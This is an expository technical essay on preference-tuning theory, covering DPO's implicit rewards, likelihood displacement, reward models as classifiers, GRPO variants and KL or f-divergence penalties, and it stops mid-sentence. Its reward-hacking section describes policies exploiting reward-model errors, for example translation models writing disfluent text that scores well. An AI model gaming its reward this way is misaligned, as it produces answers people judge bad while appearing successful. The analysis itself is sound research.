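Training data for process reward models are expensive, because every step of a solution needs its own label. A common recipe, Math-Shepherd, finishes each partial solution several times and records how often the final answer is right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that an implicit reward model supplies step scores at no extra cost. Its score for a partial answer, which is the sum of the token scores so far, equals

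β log E[exp(r/β)],

where r is the implicit reward of the complete answer and E averages over the ways the reference model might finish it. This holds for any policy and any training loss, because it only restates the rules of conditional probability. The score lies between the average reward of the possible endings, which it approaches for large β, and the best reward among them, which it approaches for small β.

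The identity guarantees that the step scores agree with the learned reward for complete answers. Whether that reward is right is another matter, so Yuan and colleagues ran an experiment. They collected eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with several losses. The trained models then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three other language models, judging each solution by its worst step. The table gives the average accuracy of the solutions they picked, and their own accuracy when they had to solve problems themselves. (NCA and KTO are two other preference-training losses.)

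| Training loss | Picking solutions | Solving problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy on right or wrong | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |

Yuan and colleagues' own version of Math-Shepherd scored 47.8% at picking solutions and used 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Extra training on step labels brought no improvement. The token-level reading therefore led to a method that needs less computation and works at least as well as the one it replaces.

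The last column fits poorly with the idea that the policy and the reward model are one thing. DPO produced the best judge but the worst solver, and KTO did the reverse. By the lemma about implicit rewards, each model is the best possible policy for its own reward, so if the DPO model's reward were accurate for all text, the model should solve problems well. A likely explanation is that the judge only has to rank solutions that other models write, whereas the solver can write text that no comparison covered.

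PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses these step scores in RL. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it updates an implicit process reward model alongside the policy, using only right-or-wrong labels on new answers. Each token's advantage combines the step scores with the final result, measured against the average for the other answers in the group. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that take many actions. It trains the step rewards with a DPO loss on pairs of whole runs, so it does not need the right-or-wrong labels that PRIME needs.

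*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that these methods train on complete answers but then score unfinished ones. The identity does not remove this problem, because the score of an unfinished answer depends on the implicit rewards of all its possible endings, and training covers very few of those endings.

### Why preferred answers become less likely

Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the gradient of their loss "increases the likelihood of the preferred completions" and decreases that of the dispreferred ones. Engineers soon noticed that the probability of both often falls, an effect researchers call *likelihood displacement*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports such a fall in the average log-probability of chosen and rejected answers across a whole test set.

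DPO's loss allows the preferred answer to become less likely during training, because it depends only on how likely the two compared answers are relative to each other. Suppose the training data for the three-answer example compare only A and C, and people choose C 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. The loss is then at its minimum whenever C is 1.23 times as likely as A. The optimum π* meets this condition, with probabilities of 0.34 for C and 0.28 for A. So does a policy that lowers C from its initial 0.1 to 0.011 and gives A 0.009 and B the remaining 0.98. The KL-penalised objective would rule out that policy, but DPO's loss has no separate penalty. The derivation recovers π* only if the comparisons connect all the answers.

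Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued in 2024 that the likelihoods of chosen answers *should* fall during training. The implicit reward, averaged over answers written by the reference model, is exactly −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy changes. In the three-answer example, this average is −0.27 at π*, yet B and C both become more likely. A falling average therefore does not imply that chosen answers become less likely. To reach that conclusion, they add that engineers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first. Typical answers from the reference model then resemble the chosen ones, so the average implicit reward of the chosen answers must drop too.

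This explanation came after the observation, which the paper cites, so it fits a known result rather than predicting a new one. In one informative check, the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning, and the implicit rewards of chosen answers stayed above zero, as the argument suggests they could. But the identity applies to any change in a policy, whether or not DPO caused it, and it doesn't determine where the lost probability goes.

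*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applied single DPO steps to single comparisons. The chosen answer became more likely, as the original gloss predicted, but so did other answers with similar meanings. When the model trains on many comparisons together, this spillover can make a chosen answer less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that this effect, called displacement, depends on how similar the hidden representations of the chosen and rejected answers are. It also shows the incompleteness of an earlier explanation, in which lowering the rejected answer's probability raises the probability of whatever was already most likely. In the simplified model behind that explanation, which keeps representations fixed, the chosen answer can never become less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much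 of the fall in the chosen answer's probability to a few outlier tokens.

Some loss of probability is harmless if it goes to equally good answers. Mathematics problems have few correct answers to which it could go, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. *Unintentional Unalignment* found that displacement can also damage safety training, even though many different answers would have been acceptable there. One response is to change the divergence from which DPO is derived, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) does.

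## Reward as a classifier

DPO trains the policy as a classifier of people's choices, using the policy's probabilities as the scores. The idea that a reward is a classifier is older than DPO and has two meanings. First, fitting an explicit reward model to comparisons is a classification problem. Second, engineers can train a classifier to tell good behaviour from the policy's own behaviour and use its output as the reward, so nobody has to define a reward or compare answers.

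### Logistic regression on pairs

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by taking a weighted sum of an input's features and applying σ to it. Suppose a reward is also a weighted sum, with a weight of 2 for answering the question and 0.5 for every hundred words. A 200-word answer that addresses the question scores 3, and a 300-word answer that doesn't scores 1.5. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first answer a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82 of being preferred. Logistic regression with the same weights gives the same number if its inputs are the differences between the two answers' features, here 1 and −1. Features of the prompt are the same for both answers, so they cancel out. The last layer of an explicit reward model does the same calculation with the network's hidden representation as the features, although training usually changes the representation too.

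*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the regression version to 1973 and uses it to explain why reward models work. Bradley–Terry was designed for tournaments, where each player has many matches. One chatbot leaderboard, for example, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate a separate score for it. Regression instead estimates scores from features that answers share. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a network fitted this way recovers the true differences in reward as the number of comparisons grows.

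They also show what the model assumes about annotators. Bradley–Terry is exactly right if each annotator sees the true reward plus a personal error, and the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which has a slightly different formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic model of rewards.

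### From a classifier's odds to a reward

Let p(x) be the probability that a demonstrator produces behaviour x, and q(x) the probability that the policy does. Show a classifier equal numbers of samples from each, and let D(x) be the probability it gives to "demonstrator". Apart from a constant factor, behaviour x contributes

p log D + q log(1 − D)

to the classifier's average log score. The derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero when D = p/(p + q). So for the best possible classifier,

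log(D/(1 − D)) = log(p/q).

The classifier's log-odds are the log ratio of the two densities, although it has only seen samples.

Suppose the demonstrator gives answers A, B and C with the probabilities of π* in the earlier example (0.28, 0.38 and 0.34), while the policy is still the reference model (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1). For answer C, D is 0.34/0.44, or about 0.77, and the log-odds are 1.23. For answer A, the log-odds are −0.77. These log-odds equal DPO's implicit rewards at β = 1, because both are log(π*/π_ref).

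The reward goes out of date as the policy changes. A policy that maximised it would always answer C. A classifier retrained on that policy would give C log-odds of −1.07, because the policy now answers C more often than the demonstrator does. Engineers therefore retrain the classifier throughout training. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is zero. Under the current policy, the ideal reward averages −KL(q‖p). Other classification losses similarly estimate other f-divergences.

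### Adversarial imitation

Before researchers applied this idea to RL, there were two main ways to imitate an expert from recordings. Behavioural cloning predicts the expert's action in each state. Small mistakes take the policy into states the expert never visited, where it makes bigger mistakes, so the method needs a lot of data. Inverse RL finds a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal and then trains a policy on it. This avoids compounding mistakes, but many versions solve a full RL problem every time they adjust the reward.

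Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that inverse RL followed by RL amounts to matching how often the expert visits each combination of state and action. Exact matching would be useless with only a few recordings, because it would forbid every situation missing from them. Their method, GAIL, instead uses a classifier to compare the policy's behaviour with the expert's. According to the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), GAIL repeatedly runs the policy, updates the classifier on the new behaviour and the expert's, and uses the classifier to improve the policy.

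Earlier methods that scaled to large problems used rewards built from hand-designed features, and they failed to imitate the expert when those features couldn't express the expert's behaviour. GAIL needs no such features, and it beat competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks. Its reward is −log(1 − D) rather than the full log-odds. This reward is never negative, so it also favours longer episodes, which is harmless only if longer episodes are better.

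Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, made the link exact. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, usually of images, against a classifier that tries to tell its output from real data. If the generator's probabilities are known, as a policy's often are, they can be substituted into the formula for D, so the classifier has to learn only p. Finn and colleagues write p as exp(−cost)/Z and show that, when Z is optimal, the classifier has the same gradient as an existing form of maximum-entropy inverse RL. The generator's loss is the expected cost minus the entropy, the usual maximum-entropy objective for a policy.

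Finn and colleagues drew a prediction from this. Engineers normally train a model by maximum likelihood when they can compute its probabilities, but the paper suggested that adversarial training might still do better, because a model too small to fit the data would then produce fewer kinds of output but more realistic ones. The two orders of the KL divergence differ in this way. Their evidence was that inverse RL can imitate behaviour that behavioural cloning can't. But cloning also suffers from compounding mistakes, so its failures may not be due to the order of the divergence.

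### Learning from successes and from goals

Demonstrations show how to do a task, but it is often easier to collect examples of the finished task, such as pictures of a nail fully hammered in. One could train a classifier on these examples and use its output as the reward for ordinary RL. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) removes the separate reward and trains a classifier C(s,a) to predict directly whether action a in state s will lead to success later.

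Most actions have no label, because success comes many steps later. The method labels the success examples 1 and computes labels for other states from the classifier's prediction one step ahead. If w is the odds of success at the next step, the label now is γw/(1 + γw), which corresponds to odds of γw, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. This is a Bellman equation written in odds, in which each step back from success multiplies the odds by γ. With γ = 0.9, a prediction of 0.75 at the next step has odds of 3, so the odds now are 2.7 and the label is 0.73.

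*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent without rewards or chosen examples of success. A classifier learns from the agent's recorded experience to distinguish states that followed an action from states taken from elsewhere in the data. Suppose a doorway makes up 3% of all recorded states but 12% of those that follow a certain action. The ideal log-odds are then log(12/3), or about 1.39. For an action followed by the doorway 6% of the time, they are about 0.69. For any fixed goal, actions with higher log-odds are therefore more likely to reach it, so the classifier can rank actions as a value function does.

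The classifier's score is the inner product of two learned representations, one of the state and action and one of the goal. RL researchers had been adding representation learning to their algorithms, but here it is the whole algorithm. The paper uses this idea to reinterpret an earlier RL method as contrastive learning, and this reinterpretation led to a new, much simpler method that performs about as well. The paper also reports that contrastive methods succeed more often than non-contrastive ones, including when trained on fixed datasets, and that they work well on images without the usual data augmentation.

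### Does RL scale better as classification?

Supervised classifiers have kept improving as networks grew, but value functions in RL often get worse with larger networks. A value function usually learns by regression, predicting a number and reducing its squared error. If regression is the obstacle, training value functions as classifiers should let RL use bigger networks, a prediction that could easily have turned out false.

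*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested value prediction as classification by dividing the range of values into bins and training the network with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The best method in the paper, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over several bins. With bins at whole numbers, a target of 2.3 becomes probabilities of 0.13, 0.46, 0.34 and 0.05 on the values 1 to 4, with the small remainder on other values. The network's prediction is the mean of the distribution it outputs, so the rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

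The clearest evidence on scaling comes from training one policy on 63 variants of the Atari game *Asteroids*. As the network grew to 44 million parameters, regression got much worse beyond a medium size, while HL-Gauss continued to improve slightly. On recorded play from 40 Atari games, regression levelled off while HL-Gauss kept improving. HL-Gauss's peak performance on simulated robot grasping was 67% better than regression's, and it did about 40% better on the word game Wordle.

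Two of the main results don't show that classification scales better than regression. With a mixture-of-experts network, HL-Gauss was about 30% better than regression at every size, so both losses benefited equally from more parameters. The gain in chess was measured against a cruder form of classification, not against regression.

The ablations complicate the explanation. Two-hot, a simpler scheme that would represent a target of 2.3 as 0.7 on 2 and 0.3 on 3, is just as much a form of classification, but it did worse than regression on single Atari games. Keeping the bins while training with squared error brought no gain. Atari experiments normally make the game repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time, and without this randomness HL-Gauss and regression did about equally well. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage also disappeared when the network evaluated a fixed policy instead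 of learning the best one, a setting where the targets change less during training.

Classification seems to help largely because RL's targets are noisy and keep changing. It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, because adding a token to a text is deterministic and GRPO has no value network.

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) presents its results as further evidence for classification. The researchers trained agents with contrastive RL on ten simulated tasks, using networks of 4 to 64 layers, and up to 1,024 on the hardest. The scores below count the steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

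| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Four-legged robot, long winding maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. Humanoids with 4-layer networks fell or threw themselves towards the goal, those with 16 layers walked, and in the U-shaped maze one with 256 layers learned to vault the wall. SAC and TD3, which learn values by regression, gained nothing from going beyond four layers. (SAC still did at least as well as the 64-layer contrastive agents in the two humanoid mazes.)

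But contrastive RL differs from SAC in more than its loss. It learns from states the agent actually reached, whereas SAC's targets depend on its own current predictions, so errors in those predictions can compound. Changing only the loss, as Farebrother and colleagues did, would distinguish between the two explanations. The architecture also matters, because the gains depended on layer normalisation, shortcut connections between layers and a particular activation function.

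Data collection also affects whether depth helps. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience. The deep network did far better when a deep agent had collected the data, but both did badly when a shallow agent had. In offline training, where the data can't improve, depth made contrastive RL much worse in two of three environments and slightly better in the third. If classification alone allowed networks to grow, depth should have helped offline too.

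### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for language, unlike a value function, only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call *order consistency*. Bradley–Terry models are also meant to estimate the probabilities of people's choices, which may be needlessly hard.

Their alternative ignores the pairs and labels every chosen answer "good" and every rejected answer "bad". It trains an ordinary classifier on single answers and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. By the density-ratio formula, this reward is the log of the ratio between an answer's frequency among winners and its frequency among losers. For the earlier answers A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and opponents drawn from the reference model, the ideal log-odds are −0.44, 0.47 and 1.37. These values rank the answers correctly, but the gaps between them are about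 10% smaller than the gaps between the true rewards.

Whether this matters depends on how the reward is used. Best-of-n depends only on which answer has the highest reward. The KL-penalised objective uses exp(r/β), so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 1 and 4, which keeps the order but raises C's share of π* from 0.34 to 0.79 at β = 1. No other value of β would restore the original π*.

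Sun and colleagues compared plain classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of helpful or harmless dialogue. They replaced the annotators with an existing reward model plus simulated errors, then used each learned reward to choose the best of 500 answers. The plain classifiers did better overall and were less affected by wrong labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Best-of-500 selection depends only on how the rewards rank the answers, so the test could not have detected any harm from distorted gaps between rewards, and the result may not carry over to RL.

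The regression view also led to the idea of comparing answers to different prompts, since it doesn't require both answers to have the same prompt. If annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large, and answers to different prompts tend to differ more, then comparing across prompts should give better labels. The benefit should be greatest when answers to the same prompt are similar. Both predictions held. When answers to the same prompt were similar, ordinary comparisons often produced a useless reward model, while comparisons across prompts produced a good one. The advantage shrank when those answers were very different.

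This counts as a *prediction supported*, but the setting favours it because the simulated annotators were designed to make fewer mistakes on larger gaps. Real people may find it much harder to compare a poem with tax advice than with another poem. DPO would also need modification to use comparisons across prompts, because Z depends on the prompt and would no longer cancel.

### GRPO as discriminative learning

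Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, apply the classifier view to RL on answers that are right or wrong. If a question has pass rate p, GRPO's advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. Correct answers make up a fraction p of the total, and p√((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)). Wrong answers get the same factor with a minus sign. Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO therefore maximises

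√(p(1 − p)) × (average score of correct answers − average score of wrong answers),

where the score rises with the probability the policy gives to an answer's tokens. The bracket resembles a standard target for classifiers called AUC, the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one.

The factor in front weights each question according to its pass rate. The weight is 0.5 at a pass rate of one half, 0.3 at one in ten and 0.1 at one in a hundred. Someone designing a classifier would have no reason to include this weight, so Li and colleagues predicted that training would go faster without it. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the weight soon led to more training questions that the model always solved and fewer that it never solved.

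The full method, DisCO, also replaces GRPO's clipping with a limit on how far each update can move the policy, measured by KL divergence. If one correct answer outscores 99 of 100 wrong ones, AUC is 0.99, although the policy still prefers a wrong answer. DisCO therefore borrows a remedy for unbalanced data and concentrates on the wrong answers with the highest scores. The table gives average pass rates on six mathematics benchmarks.

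| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.6% | 51.3% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 59.2% |
| Dr. GRPO (weight of p(1 − p)) | 44.3% | 57.5% |
| DAPO (looser upper clipping limit) | 47.3% | 57.0% |
| TRPA (DPO loss, no weight) | 47.0% | 57.8% |
| DisCO | 53.3% | 62.5% |

The weight can't be the whole explanation. TRPA also lacks it, yet was only slightly better than GRPO on the small model and worse on the large one. In a separate ablation, putting clipping back into a basic version of DisCO made the policy's outputs much less varied and lowered its scores. Part of DisCO's gain therefore comes from removing clipping, which doesn't require viewing GRPO as a classifier. The emphasis on high-scoring wrong answers did come from that view, and it helped in every setting tried. Li and colleagues report the best of several checkpoints for every method, and DisCO had an extra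 hyperparameter to tune, so the exact margins may not be reliable.

### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Researchers in translation and summarisation have long built programs, called evaluation metrics, that score generated text. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that a reward model also scores generated text. The main difference is that a metric measures a finished system, while a reward model helps train one. Metrics also tend to judge one narrow quality, whereas a reward model has to cover many tasks.

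Calling reward models evaluation metrics only relabels them, but it revealed that two groups had been working separately on the same problem. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations went to the other field. Almost 40% of the citations in papers on reward models went to other work on rewards and RL.

If metrics and reward models are the same kind of tool, a good metric should do well on a benchmark for reward models. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark whose creators had called for more sophisticated methods. On hard translations from English into Chinese, it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From English into German, it was one point behind the best model tested. It did much worse on translations into English,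 scoring 59% from Chinese, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. The benchmark should therefore have included CometKiwi as a baseline, although the metric is not a general replacement for reward models.

In a second test, on whether summaries are faithful to their sources, a dedicated metric had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best general language model. The metric had an advantage because it was trained on ratings from the same collection.

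### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* happens when a policy earns high rewards for answers that people would judge to be bad. The classifier view suggests that this happens because the classifier fails on unfamiliar inputs, which was also one of Rafailov and colleagues' reasons for the KL penalty. This explanation fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the true score eventually falls as the policy drifts. But people already knew about both reward hacking and the KL penalty, so the classifier view has so far described the problem without predicting anything new.

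Unfamiliar inputs can't explain every case either. Gehrmann recounts how researchers once trained translation and summarisation models on measures of word overlap with a reference text, and the models learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Those measures are fixed formulas, with no training data for a text to differ from. A learned reward model can also fail on ordinary text. If annotators favour long answers regardless of content, a classifier that predicts their choices correctly will reward padding.

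The two causes call for different remedies, so an experiment can distinguish them. GAIL retrains its classifier on the policy's latest behaviour in every round, whereas basic RLHF fits a reward model once. If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, ten thousand new comparisons of the policy's latest answers should reduce reward hacking much more than the same number of comparisons like the original ones. If the annotators are biased, neither should help much.

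In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same large model supplied both the labels and the true score, so biased labels can't explain why the true score fell. The smaller reward models must have made their own mistakes. But those models stayed fixed while the policies trained, so the experiments didn't test whether retraining them on new comparisons would have prevented the fall.

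## Preference tuning as divergence minimisation

The claim that preference tuning is about divergences can mean two things. One is that training reduces a divergence between the policy and a target distribution, as RLHF does with KL(π‖π*). The other is that the training loss estimates the divergence between the good and bad answers in the dataset. This second divergence depends only on the data, so training improves the estimate without changing the divergence itself.

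### Which divergence, and over what

Finn and colleagues' results left it unclear whether adversarial imitation beats behavioural cloning because of the direction of its KL divergence or because it avoids compounding errors. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) separated these explanations in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. Behavioural cloning minimises KL(expert‖policy) over actions, averaged over the states the expert visited. AIRL, an adversarial method related to GAIL, minimises KL(policy‖expert) over how often each state-action pair occurs. AIRL therefore reverses the direction of the divergence and also accounts for the states that the policy's own actions lead to.

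Writing both methods as divergences revealed an untried combination, which keeps the order of cloning's divergence but compares visits to states, as AIRL does. Ghasemipour and colleagues built it and tested it on simulated robots. It did about as well as AIRL, and both beat cloning when there were few demonstrations. Most of the advantage therefore came from matching the states, and the order of the divergence mattered much less. The divergence view led to a new method, and the experiments with that method tested an explanation the view had suggested.

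In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) kept the target distribution fixed and varied the divergence. No divergence was best throughout. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, often gave a good compromise between matching the target and keeping answers diverse. Every f-divergence they used is zero when the policy equals the target, so the results differed only because the trained policies did not reach it.

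Changing the divergence in the *penalty* is a different step, because it moves the target itself. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Reverse KL*. If the penalty is β D_f(π‖π_ref), setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each answer gives

r = β f′(π/π_ref) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as β log Z did. The resulting method, f-DPO, is DPO with f′(π/π_ref) in place of log(π/π_ref). Choosing f(u) = u log u gives f′(u) = log u + 1 and recovers DPO. The derivation requires f′ to fall to minus infinity as its input approaches zero. Otherwise the optimal policy may assign some answers zero probability, and the equation fails for those answers.

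### A penalty against over-optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, where a policy exploits errors in a reward learned from a fixed dataset. The combined divergence has f(u) = u log u + (u − 1)²/2. This changes log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss to log(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref.

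Suppose all answers are equally good, and a reward model scores them all correctly except one, which it overrates by 10 points. The reference model writes that answer once in a million attempts. With the KL penalty and β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the answer's odds by e^20 and gives it 99.8% of the time. With the added term, the optimal policy is only about 18 times as likely as the reference model to give it, or about twice in 100,000 answers.

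A short inequality explains the difference. Let e be the reward model's error on an answer. Its average under the policy equals the average of (π/π_ref) × e under the reference model, which is at most

√(E_π[π/π_ref] × E_ref[e²]).

The first factor is 1 plus the usual chi-squared divergence, whose f is (u − 1)². The second is the mean squared error, which is small if the reward model fits answers from the reference model well. Limiting the KL divergence gives no comparable bound, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

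Huang and colleagues prove that the reward of any comparison policy π exceeds that of their policy by at most an amount proportional to √(M/n), where M is E_π[π/π_ref] and n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. In the three-answer example, M is about 1.8 for π* and 10 for a policy that always gives answer C. The guarantee is therefore stronger against policies that the data cover well than against those that favour rare answers. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the policies under consideration include the optimum.

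The same limit applies when a rare answer really is excellent. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would barely improve at it, so the method suits models that already succeed at the task fairly often.

### Does the order of the KL divergence decide diversity?

KL(π‖target) is called the *reverse* KL divergence and KL(target‖π) the *forward* one. The standard textbook description is that minimising the reverse divergence picks out a few peaks of the target, while minimising the forward divergence covers all of them. Many people have concluded from this that replacing the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π_ref‖π) will keep a language model's answers diverse.

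GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this doesn't follow. The textbook contrast applies when the policy is too simple to match the target, as with the small network that could not tell B from C. A flexible policy can match a target with several peaks under either order. Moreover, putting a forward KL divergence in the penalty does not make training minimise a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. It gives a different optimum,

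π = β π_ref / (Λ − r),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the earlier answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the two penalties give:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, KL(π‖π_ref) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Forward, KL(π_ref‖π) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Reverse, KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Forward, KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

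At β = 1, the forward penalty concentrates more on the best answer than the reverse penalty does. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty keeps a little more variety, but the extra variety consists of worse answers. In this example, β matters much more than the choice between the two penalties.

Under the usual penalty, a reward gap multiplies an answer's odds by exp(gap/β), so the odds are extremely sensitive to small differences in reward. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it is about 10^43. An answer that scores 0.9 gets almost no probability compared with one that scores 1, even if the reward model's error is larger than 0.1.

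Under the usual penalty, answers with equal rewards have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds under the forward penalty.

The formula also makes numerical predictions. In one simulation, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model gave them log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, favouring the worse one. The optimum should switch to the better answer when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. This is a *prediction supported*, but in a problem small enough for training to get very close to the optimum.

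The researchers then asked a 3-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Under ordinary training with a KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The theory explains why training would not even out the two answers, but the collapse went further than it requires. The optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s at every β, so the training process itself must have contributed to the runs that settled on 2.

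Their remedy, MARA, changes the rewards so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability:

1. Choose a threshold that separates good answers from the rest.
2. Among the good answers in a batch, find the one that the reference model considers most likely, and call it z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

If answers A and B are both correct and the reference model favours A by 2 to 1, B receives an extra β log 2 points. At β = 0.01 this is only 0.007, but it is enough to make the two equally likely at the optimum.

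With MARA, many runs of the number task gave 1s and 2s almost equally often. In a test on creative questions, MARA scored higher than GRPO on a second reward model not used in training (1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward one, against 1.32). It also did better on most measures of diversity, though not on one based on meaning. The forward version's lead over the reverse version in that comparison was about the size of the statistical error. In drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules, but they were not clearly more varied in structure.

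*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the objective and treats the KL penalty as merely counteracting collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. If the denominators stay fixed during each update, this amounts to imitating outcomes weighted by their rewards, and the policy's probabilities become proportional to the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0.9 then give odds of 1.1 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 above.

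### A target that people's choices reveal

In all these methods the target depends on β, which creates a trade-off that *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes. With more data, an engineer should rely less on the reference model and lower β towards zero. But the optimum then becomes a policy that always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Keeping β fixed avoids this, but it also prevents the policy from ever learning everything in the data.

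The paper instead assumes that an ideal language model exists and that people's choices reveal it. The chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

π_ideal(a)^γ / (π_ideal(a)^γ + π_ideal(b)^γ),

where γ is a positive number that engineers have to choose. This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward γ log π_ideal. If people choose C over A 88% of the time and γ = 0.5, the ideal model must write C about 55 times as often as A. RLHF with β = 0.5 would make C only 9 times as likely, because the reference model started out favouring A.

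This assumption leads to three training objectives. The first resembles DPO but moves the reference model out of the comparison and into a separate KL penalty. The second trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's predicted preferences. The third is close to RLHF but adds an entropy bonus. For each objective, the paper proves that the KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proofs leave out the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

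The guaranteed upper bound on error is smaller for the objective resembling RLHF than for the one resembling DPO, and the paper presents this as the first theoretical explanation of why RLHF usually does better. RLHF's advantage was already known, so the theory accommodates it rather than predicting it. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that a method's actual error is smaller.

The assumption about preferences is stronger than it looks, because it requires the ideal model to write two equally liked answers equally often, even if one is a single word and the other fills a page. Long answers can be worded in many ways, so each particular wording is normally very unlikely. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that it makes explicit what existing methods already rely on, and its methods were competitive with strong baselines in experiments.

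### The loss as an estimate of a divergence

The second claim about divergences comes from *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Let p be the distribution of good answers and q the distribution of bad ones. We have samples from both but can't compute either distribution, so we have to estimate the divergence D_f(p‖q) from them.

For a convex function f, define its *conjugate* as

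f*(t) = the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u.

It follows that f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t) for every u and t. Now put the ratio p/q in place of u and any score T(y) in place of t, then average under q:

D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_p[T] − E_q[f*(T)].

The two sides are equal when T = f′(p/q). Searching for the score T that maximises the right side therefore estimates the divergence using only sample averages. This is the *variational form* of an f-divergence.

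To turn it into a training loss, Haldar and colleagues build T from the implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref). An increasing function g keeps the score in the range where f* is finite, and training minimises

−E_p[g(r̂)] + E_q[f*(g(r̂))].

Different choices of f recover known losses:

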